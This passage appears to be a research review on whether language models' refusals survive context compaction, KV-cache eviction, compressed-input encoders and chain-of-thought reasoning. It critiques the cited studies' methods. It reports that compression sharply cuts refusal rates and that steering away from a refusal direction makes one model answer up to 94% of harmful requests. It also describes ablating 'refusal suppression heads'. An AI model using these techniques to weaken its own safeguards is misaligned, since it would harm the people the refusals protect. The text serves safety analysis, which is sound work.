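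Such losses also happen in ordinary use. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 coding sessions and found that summaries kept about 81% of users' constraints. The summaries dropped 6.2% of the descriptions of what to build, but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. These limits exist only in the text, while a refusal learned in training remains possible after compaction. However, a summary might remove the details that would have triggered the refusal.

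Information can also disappear after the model has read the text. To avoid repeating work, each attention layer caches a key and a value vector for every token. Attention heads use the keys to compute match scores and copy information from the values. Some systems delete part of this cache to save memory. *AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) proposes that this can remove the tokens that carry evidence of harm. It reports that the average key of a complete prompt separates harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, with a score of 0.996. This shows that the cache contains such evidence, but not that deleting tokens removes it.

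In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B 200 harmful requests, each after 2,048 tokens of neutral filler, and then deleted about 70% of the cache. Refusals appeared to fall from 98.0% to 80.5% when counted by keyword matching, but a trained classifier measured 99.0% before the deletion and 99.5% after. A human annotator agreed with the classifier in 53 of 56 disputed cases. Most of the disputed responses declined to help without using a standard refusal phrase.

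The deletion left only the first four tokens and the most recent 30%. The request came last, so this experiment tests the loss of earlier text, not of the request. The result also depends on which requests are used. With the official HarmBench prompts, the classifier's figure fell from 97.0% to 92.5%.

### Compressed requests

Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, compressed the request itself. A separate network, the encoder, converted the whole request into a small set of vectors, and the chat model read those instead of the original tokens. One encoder, ICAE, produces a fixed number of vectors, while the number from the other, ARC, depends on the length of the text. These are the refusal rates for harmful requests before and after compression:

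| Model and encoder | Researchers' own prompts | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.82% → 10.9% | 57.5% → 16.5% | 62.69% → 20.38% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, ARC | 20.51% → 8.97% | 28.5% → 23.5% | 42.88% → 31.54% |
| Llama-2-7B, ICAE | 97.44% → 85.9% | 99.0% → 77.0% | 99.62% → 90.96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC | 96.15% → 36.54% | 84.0% → 47.5% | 93.46% → 70.19% |

The refusal rate fell in all 12 comparisons, but by very different amounts. On the researchers' own 156 test prompts, Mistral v0.3's refusals fell from 32 to 14. Nguyen and Lin argue that the encoders learn to preserve a text's meaning, but that nothing in their training encourages them to preserve whatever triggers refusal. They report no reconstruction scores for the harmful prompts, but their example answers stay on the topic of the request, so at least some of the meaning survived.

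For the two ICAE models, they also examined hidden states at the last input position. They trained a probe on uncompressed prompts to predict refusal and used its weights as a refusal direction. Harmful prompts that the models normally refused had positive average projections onto this direction at every layer. After compression, the averages became negative and close to those of prompts the models answer.

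This collapse may not mean that the refusal signal is lost. Llama-2's projection collapsed as well, yet it still refused 85.9% of the compressed requests. For Llama-2, at least, a negative projection doesn't mean that the model will answer. The probe was trained only on ordinary text, so compressed input may shift the hidden states along the probe's direction for reasons unrelated to refusal, or the model may represent refusal along a different direction.

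There is better evidence that information about harm survives compression. Nguyen and Lin trained a simple classifier to detect harmful intent in the ICAE vectors, and used it to control how strongly they steered each vector towards refusal. At the strongest setting, Mistral's refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 20.38% to 81.15%, above its rate of 62.69% without compression. Refusals of safe prompts stayed near zero. Without the classifier, the same steering caused many refusals of safe prompts, especially in Llama-2. The compressed vectors must therefore contain something that distinguishes harmful prompts from safe ones, although it could partly be subject matter, since fewer than half of the prompts had a closely matched counterpart.

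The results suggest, but don't prove, that compression mainly weakens the link between recognising harm and refusing. The classifier read the encoder's output, not the chat model's hidden states, so the chat model might not recognise the harm that the classifier detects. The steering vector is also inconclusive, because Nguyen and Lin computed it by comparing prompts with and without a statement that the request broke the rules. It may supply a new reason to refuse instead of restoring the one that compression removed.

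A direct test would train a harmfulness probe on the chat model's own hidden states for compressed requests, using closely matched harmful and harmless pairs. If the probe succeeded on requests the model answered, information about harm would have reached the chat model without producing a refusal. If it failed at every layer, that information would more likely have been lost earlier, between the encoder's output and the chat model's reading of it.

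## The model's own reasoning as context

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model can attend to this text when it writes the answer, so the reasoning becomes earlier context, much like a user's message or a tool's output. An ordinary chat model has one boundary where a decision to refuse has to show, and a reasoning model has two. These are the end of the prompt, where the reasoning begins, and the fixed tokens that close the reasoning, just before the first word of the answer. The closing tokens are called the "decision position" below. Words already placed at the start of an answer can also act as context.

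The decision could form at either boundary or anywhere between them. The reasoning comes after the request, so it can only influence later positions. The hidden states at the end of a given prompt are the same in every run, so if the model refuses in one run and answers in another, the difference must come from the tokens it generated. A model usually draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so these can vary between runs.

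### Resampling the reasoning sentence by sentence

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, used this randomness to test whether the reasoning matters. They gave four open-weight models 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, a model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning, and then five separate answers to each piece. A judge model scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. These are the average standard deviations of the scores:

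| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers after the same reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The scores varied less when the reasoning stayed the same, which suggests that the written reasoning affects the outcome. Part of the drop is a statistical artefact, though, because a standard deviation from five answers tends to be smaller than one from 25, especially when one outcome is rare. If a model refused a prompt one time in ten regardless of its reasoning, the smaller sample alone would lower the standard deviation by about a third, and by more if refusals were rarer. The averages therefore overstate the effect, except perhaps in GPT-OSS-20B, where almost no variation remained.

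Individual prompts give clearer evidence. For one prompt, the Llama-based DeepSeek model complied fully in all ten further answers after each of two of the five pieces of reasoning, and refused in all ten after each of the other three.

To find where the outcome settles, the researchers cut the reasoning off before the first sentence, after the first, after the second, and so on. From each cutoff, the model wrote the rest of the reasoning and an answer ten times. If all ten answers agree, the outcome has probably settled by that point.

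They ran this test only on prompts where the reasoning clearly determined the outcome. The standard deviation had to be at least 0.43 across all answers to the prompt, but average at most 0.03 across answers that followed the same reasoning. They drew 32 such prompts for the Llama-based DeepSeek model and 32 for GPT-OSS-20B. The variation fell sharply early on in the DeepSeek model, often after a single sentence, but shrank gradually over the course of the reasoning in GPT-OSS-20B.

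The researchers then had the DeepSeek model continue each of several opening sentences 15 times. For one harmful request, five openings with similar meanings gave average compliance scores ranging from 0.00 to 0.98. The same openings had broadly similar effects in the Qwen-based DeepSeek model. Both models learned from the same larger model and may have learned this pattern from it, but the researchers did not test the larger model.

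The selection excludes most prompts. If a model always refuses or always answers a request, there is no variation to trace. With five pieces of reasoning, a four-to-one split gives a standard deviation of only about 0.4, so the test also excludes prompts where the reasoning changes the outcome only occasionally. The limit of 0.03 removes prompts where the outcome still varied after the reasoning was complete, so the test could not have detected a decision left to chance at the closing tokens. The results show where reasoning settles the outcome when it does, but not how often that happens.

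Each model also had its own set of prompts, which complicates the comparison. The published examples for the DeepSeek model are openly harmful requests, while those for GPT-OSS-20B are closer to borderline and include a persuasive post against surrogacy. GPT-OSS-20B probably refuses openly harmful requests too consistently for them to qualify. In any model, the outcome may take longer to settle when the request is borderline. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that training may be one factor in the difference, because the DeepSeek model learned to imitate another model's reasoning instead of finding its own strategies through reward, but they note that the models also differ in size.

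### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict from a model's hidden states whether it would refuse. They used 256 examples, a mix of harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, and took each hidden state from the last layer at the final token before the answer. The probe was over 95% accurate on held-out examples. They then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning, and called its estimated probability of refusal the refusal score.

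In models that often gave harmful answers, including the two DeepSeek models above, the score rose gradually, levelled off and then dropped abruptly at the closing tokens. The researchers call this drop the "refusal cliff". Before the drop, the score was about as high as in related models with better safety training. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which refuse more reliably, showed little or no drop. Yin, Leong and colleagues conclude that the less reliable models recognise the harm and intend to refuse until the end of their reasoning, when something suppresses the refusal.

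The evidence for that earlier intention is weak. The probe's training examples don't separate harm from refusal, so it may respond to a harmful subject alone. Reasoning about a harmful request stays on that subject, which could keep the score high even if the model has no plan to refuse. The probe was also trained at only one position. Yamaguchi and colleagues found generally low cosine similarities between refusal directions from the end of the prompt and those from the reasoning, so a direction that predicts refusal at one position may mean something else at another.

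The low score at the closing tokens is partly just another measure of the model's behaviour. The last layer's state at the final token determines the first word of the answer, so if the model is about to comply, a probe trained to predict refusal at that position should give a low score, whatever happened earlier. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) makes a related point about probes that predict which answer a model will choose. Just before the model names an answer, its hidden state must contain the information needed to name it, so a probe can succeed there without having found a decision.

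In one experiment that depends less on the probe, the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the models answer immediately, and the models refused more often. The later reasoning therefore seems to make these models less likely to refuse, although an abrupt ending is also an unusual input.

#### The suppression heads

The researchers next looked for attention heads that might cause the drop. At the closing tokens, they took the vector $o$ that each head adds to the residual stream and gave it to the probe on its own:

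$$s = w \cdot o + b,$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and constant. A small number of heads, scattered over the deeper layers, had strongly negative contributions. The researchers call them "refusal suppression heads".

This calculation is a form of attribution and changes nothing in the model, so it can't show that the answer depends on these heads. It also applies a probe for complete last-layer states to the output of one head, sometimes many layers earlier, so it leaves out what the later layers do with that output.

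The causal evidence comes from a separate ablation. Setting 10% of the heads to zero more than doubled the refusal score at the last token. Setting 3% to zero (about 31 of 1,024 heads in the Llama-based model) reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. The unmodified Qwen-based and Llama-based DeepSeek models gave harmful answers to 31.2% and 32.0% of the requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set.

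The ablation shows that these heads affect the rate of harmful answers, but not that they do so at the closing tokens, because it scales each head's output at every position and may also change the reasoning that the model writes. The paper describes no comparison with random heads and no check that the ablated models still answer harmless requests. Broken text would also count as a success, since it isn't a harmful answer, and the researchers avoided removing more heads during generation because the text might collapse. They acknowledge these risks to other abilities and that later components may compensate. Replacing the heads' outputs only at the closing tokens, with the reasoning unchanged, would test their explanation more directly.

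The researchers also used the cliff to choose training data. They trained the DeepSeek models on the 700 safety examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000, and harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell to 3.0% and 5.0%. But the other selection methods they compared all kept at least 5,600 examples. The comparison didn't include a random set of 700, so it isn't clear that the examples with the largest drops were especially useful.

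### Steering with the reasoning fixed, removed or regenerated

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the influence of the written reasoning from that of the hidden states. They used 100 harmful requests that the Llama-based DeepSeek model always refused without intervention. They estimated a refusal direction at the end of the prompt by difference in means, then steered the model away from refusal while varying how they handled the reasoning. The figures with steering are the best results across the layers they tried.

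| Reasoning | Steering during the answer | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| Removed | Yes | 70% |
| Regenerated under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Regenerated under steering, then reused | No | 48% |

With the original reasoning, a direction estimated at the closing tokens gave 43%, but 100 requests are too few to distinguish this from 39%. Small differences are also uncertain because the classifier that labelled the answers agreed with human labels on 86% of a sample of 50.

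Leaving out the row with no reasoning gives a two-by-two comparison of original or altered reasoning, with steering off or on during the answer. Altering only the reasoning text, with steering off, raised the share of answered requests from 0% to 48%, so this increase must have come from the words. Turning on steering with the original text raised the share from 0% to 39%, so that increase must have come from the altered hidden states. Doing both raised it to 94%, close to the sum of the two separate effects, 87%.

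However, written text also acts through hidden states, because the model computes them from the text. The experiment separates changing the words from pushing the hidden states directly. But the push applied to every token, including the request and the fixed reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the refusal signal is normally present at the decision position and how much the model retrieves from earlier text when the answer begins.

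When the reasoning was removed, the share of requests the steered model answered rose from 39% to 70%, which the researchers interpret as evidence that the original reasoning rebuilds the refusal. The comparison doesn't include the unsteered model without reasoning as a control. The unsteered model refused all 100 requests after reasoning about them, but it might answer some without reasoning. If it answered a hypothetical 30, steering would account for only 40 of the 70 answers.

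The result also seems to conflict with the experiment by Yin, Leong and colleagues, in which less reasoning led to more refusals. The choice of requests could explain the difference. Yang, Meier and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused, so the original reasoning had usually ended in favour of refusing. Yin, Leong and colleagues also included requests that the models would have answered, and the reasoning about those requests could have led towards an answer. Even within one model, reasoning may favour refusing some requests and answering others.

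Steering from the start could affect the answer directly and also change the reasoning that came before it. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar for decisions about calling tools. A probe could often predict the decision before the reasoning began, and when steering reversed the decision, the reasoning often justified the new choice. In an informal reading of examples from the refusal experiment, the original reasoning tended to stress ethical objections, while the steered reasoning left them out. The researchers did not remove the objections to see whether the answer changed, so the table doesn't show which words had the effect.

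### When the model decides

The three studies give different accounts of when a model decides whether to refuse. Yamaguchi and colleagues place the decision within the reasoning, early in one model and more gradually in another. Yin, Leong and colleagues place the crucial change at the closing tokens. Yang, Meier and colleagues find that text and hidden states both contribute, which doesn't require the decision to happen at a single moment.

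Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, argue that whether a model refuses is mostly settled before it starts reasoning. They trained probes on the hidden state of the first reasoning token in four models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Within both the harmful and the benign prompts, the probes ranked a refused prompt above an answered one 84% to 95% of the time. The first word of the reasoning was a poor predictor. Probes on the prompt were weak until near its end and then improved sharply, so the information that predicts refusal seems to form just before the reasoning begins.

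This is compatible with the result from sentence resampling. Suppose a model always refuses 45 of 100 prompts and always answers another 45. For the remaining ten, the outcome depends on the reasoning it writes in each run, and it refuses half the time. A probe at the first token could predict 95% of the outcomes, but it could do no better than chance on the last ten prompts, because the hidden state is the same in every run that starts with the same token. Ri and colleagues used broad collections of prompts, while the resampling test used prompts deliberately chosen to resemble the last ten.

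An outcome can also be predictable from the prompt and still depend on the reasoning, since a prompt may reliably lead to reasoning that ends in a refusal. Turning the reasoning off tests for this dependence better than a probe does. When Ri and colleagues did so, 70% to 97% of prompts kept the same majority outcome, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Most prompts therefore led to that outcome without the reasoning, but for up to 30% the reasoning changed it. Reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more overall and the other three models comply more, and it didn't make any model better on both types of prompt.

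They also cut the reasoning at different points and sampled eight answers from each cut. The answers already agreed closely after the first 20% of the reasoning, which the researchers take as evidence that later reasoning rarely changes the outcome. But their measure only compares answers from the same cut. If the model answered directly after each cut, as the description suggests, it could refuse all eight times at 20% and comply all eight times at the end, with perfect agreement at both points. The resampling test avoids this problem because the model wrote the rest of its reasoning after each cut.

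In a stronger, sentence-level test, they looked for places where the reasoning switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance, and sampled 100 answers before and after each switch. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no significant effect on the answers. About three-quarters came when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed. When a switch did have an effect, it was nearly always in the direction the text implied. Text that looks like deliberation is therefore often irrelevant to the outcome, though some of it matters.

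Hidden states from eventual refusals and eventual answers were easy to separate at the start of the reasoning, harder in the middle, and easier again at the end. This suggests another explanation for the refusal cliff. In the middle, a harmful request may produce similar hidden states whether or not the model goes on to refuse, so a high refusal score there would not show that the model was going to refuse. However, the measure of separation also falls when states within each group vary more. The wording varies much more in the middle than at the first token, which may account for part of the drop.

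Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, compared three DeepSeek reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families and found a drop at the start of the reasoning. On harmful requests, the refusal signal fell sharply at the reasoning models' first generated token but stayed high in the chat models. The comparison is uneven because a chat model starts its refusal at that token, while a reasoning model starts its reasoning. Most of the reasoning models' responses began with a word such as "Okay" even when the models later refused, so the drop can't be a final decision to comply.

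Adding the refusal direction at that first token reduced harmful answers from 49.2% to 15.0% in the Qwen-based 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.4% to 7.4% in the Llama-based one. A small change at the start of the reasoning can therefore have a large effect, which fits the finding that outcomes often settle after one sentence in the Llama-based model. The reduction doesn't show that the natural drop causes the harmful answers, since adding the direction might work at many positions. A related intervention, which placed a specially trained token at the same position, raised the error rate on XSTest from 13.2% to 37.2% in the Qwen-based model.

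Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest that the model decides later. In *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), a medical model showed signs of concern about safety while processing unsafe requests, whether it later refused or complied. Signs of refusal appeared at that stage in only 5 of the 14 refused cases, but in all 14 once the model was generating text. The comparison group contained only six requests. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied whether an agent chose to act or abstain. Probes predicted this choice poorly through three-quarters of the reasoning (0.64 to 0.68) and very well at the end (0.976). But by then the hidden state may contain information copied from the written explanation, so the late rise doesn't show when the model first had a reason to abstain.

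The prompt seems to settle the outcome in most cases, and the model's own words settle it in a minority where either outcome is possible. There is less support for a separate mechanism that reverses a settled refusal at the closing tokens. A researcher could test for one directly by taking two pieces of reasoning for the same prompt, one that leads to refusal and one that leads to an answer, and copying the hidden states at the closing tokens from one run into the other. If the outcome changed, the information at those tokens would be enough to override the written reasoning, at least for the start of the answer. Repeating this after each sentence, at tokens that the two texts share, would show how early such a change becomes possible. Because both runs use the same request, a difference in harmfulness could not explain the result.
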